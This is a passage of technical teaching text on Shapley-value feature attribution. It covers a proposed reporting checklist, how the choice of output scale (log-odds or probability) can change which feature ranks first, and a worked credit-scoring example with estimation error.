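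In Sheh's own example of three people paddling a kayak, the Shapley formula gives each team size the same total weight, so the slides are wrong to state that it gives bigger teams more weight than smaller ones. Even a high SHAP value can mislead, as with the unused input in the switch example, so the slides' suggestion to pay attention only to very high values also needs correcting.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution. The survey offers it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The items are:

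- **What is being explained:** the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference group.
- **How the values were computed:** the value function, how coalitions were sampled, which axioms hold, and the estimation error.
- **How well they hold up:** checks that the values depend on what the model learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

The choice of output can change the top reason. Suppose a model adds the effects of two features to get the log-odds of repayment, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A refused applicant has log-odds of −2, which is a repayment chance of about 12%. Everyone in the reference group gets 1 more than she does from the first feature. From the second feature, 15% of them get 10 more than she does and the rest get the same.

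| Output explained | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | **−1.5** |
| Probability | **−0.14** | −0.12 |

The second feature ranks first on the log-odds scale because its average gap is 1.5. On the probability scale, an advantage of 10 adds little more than an advantage of 5, because a probability can't rise above 1. The first feature therefore ranks higher on that scale, although the model, the applicant and the reference group are the same.

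The checklist can also help when two analysts disagree. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey recommends first checking that both analysts explained the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and reference groups, and then measuring the estimation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

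*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows how short a report can be with an example for a credit-risk model with 14 features. The example report lists the output (the probability of default), the value function (marginal) and the reference group (1,000 records from the training data). It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how their Shapley values should be read.

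The example states that there is no sampling error because the software computes the values exactly, but using only 1,000 reference records introduces error. The checklist also has no separate item for the question the attribution should answer, so readers have to infer it from the output and the reference group.

For the applicant with 180 points, a lender could report:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
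| Question | Why did she score lower than people who narrowly passed? |
| Output | Total points, not the chance of default |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Reference group | 50 recent applicants at or just above 200 points |
| Result | Credit history −22, debt −10, missed payments −8, income +18 |
| Estimation error | About 2 points for each value |

The standard error of 2 points assumes that each factor's points have a standard deviation of about 14 in the reference group, because $14/\sqrt{50}\approx2$. If the factors vary independently, the difference between two values has a standard error of about 2.8. The 12-point gap between credit history and debt is more than four times that, so a different sample of 50 people would be very unlikely to change the top reason. Debt and missed payments are only 2 points apart, so another sample could easily reverse them. These errors cover only the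 choice of reference applicants, and the reasons could change by more if the lender retrained its model.
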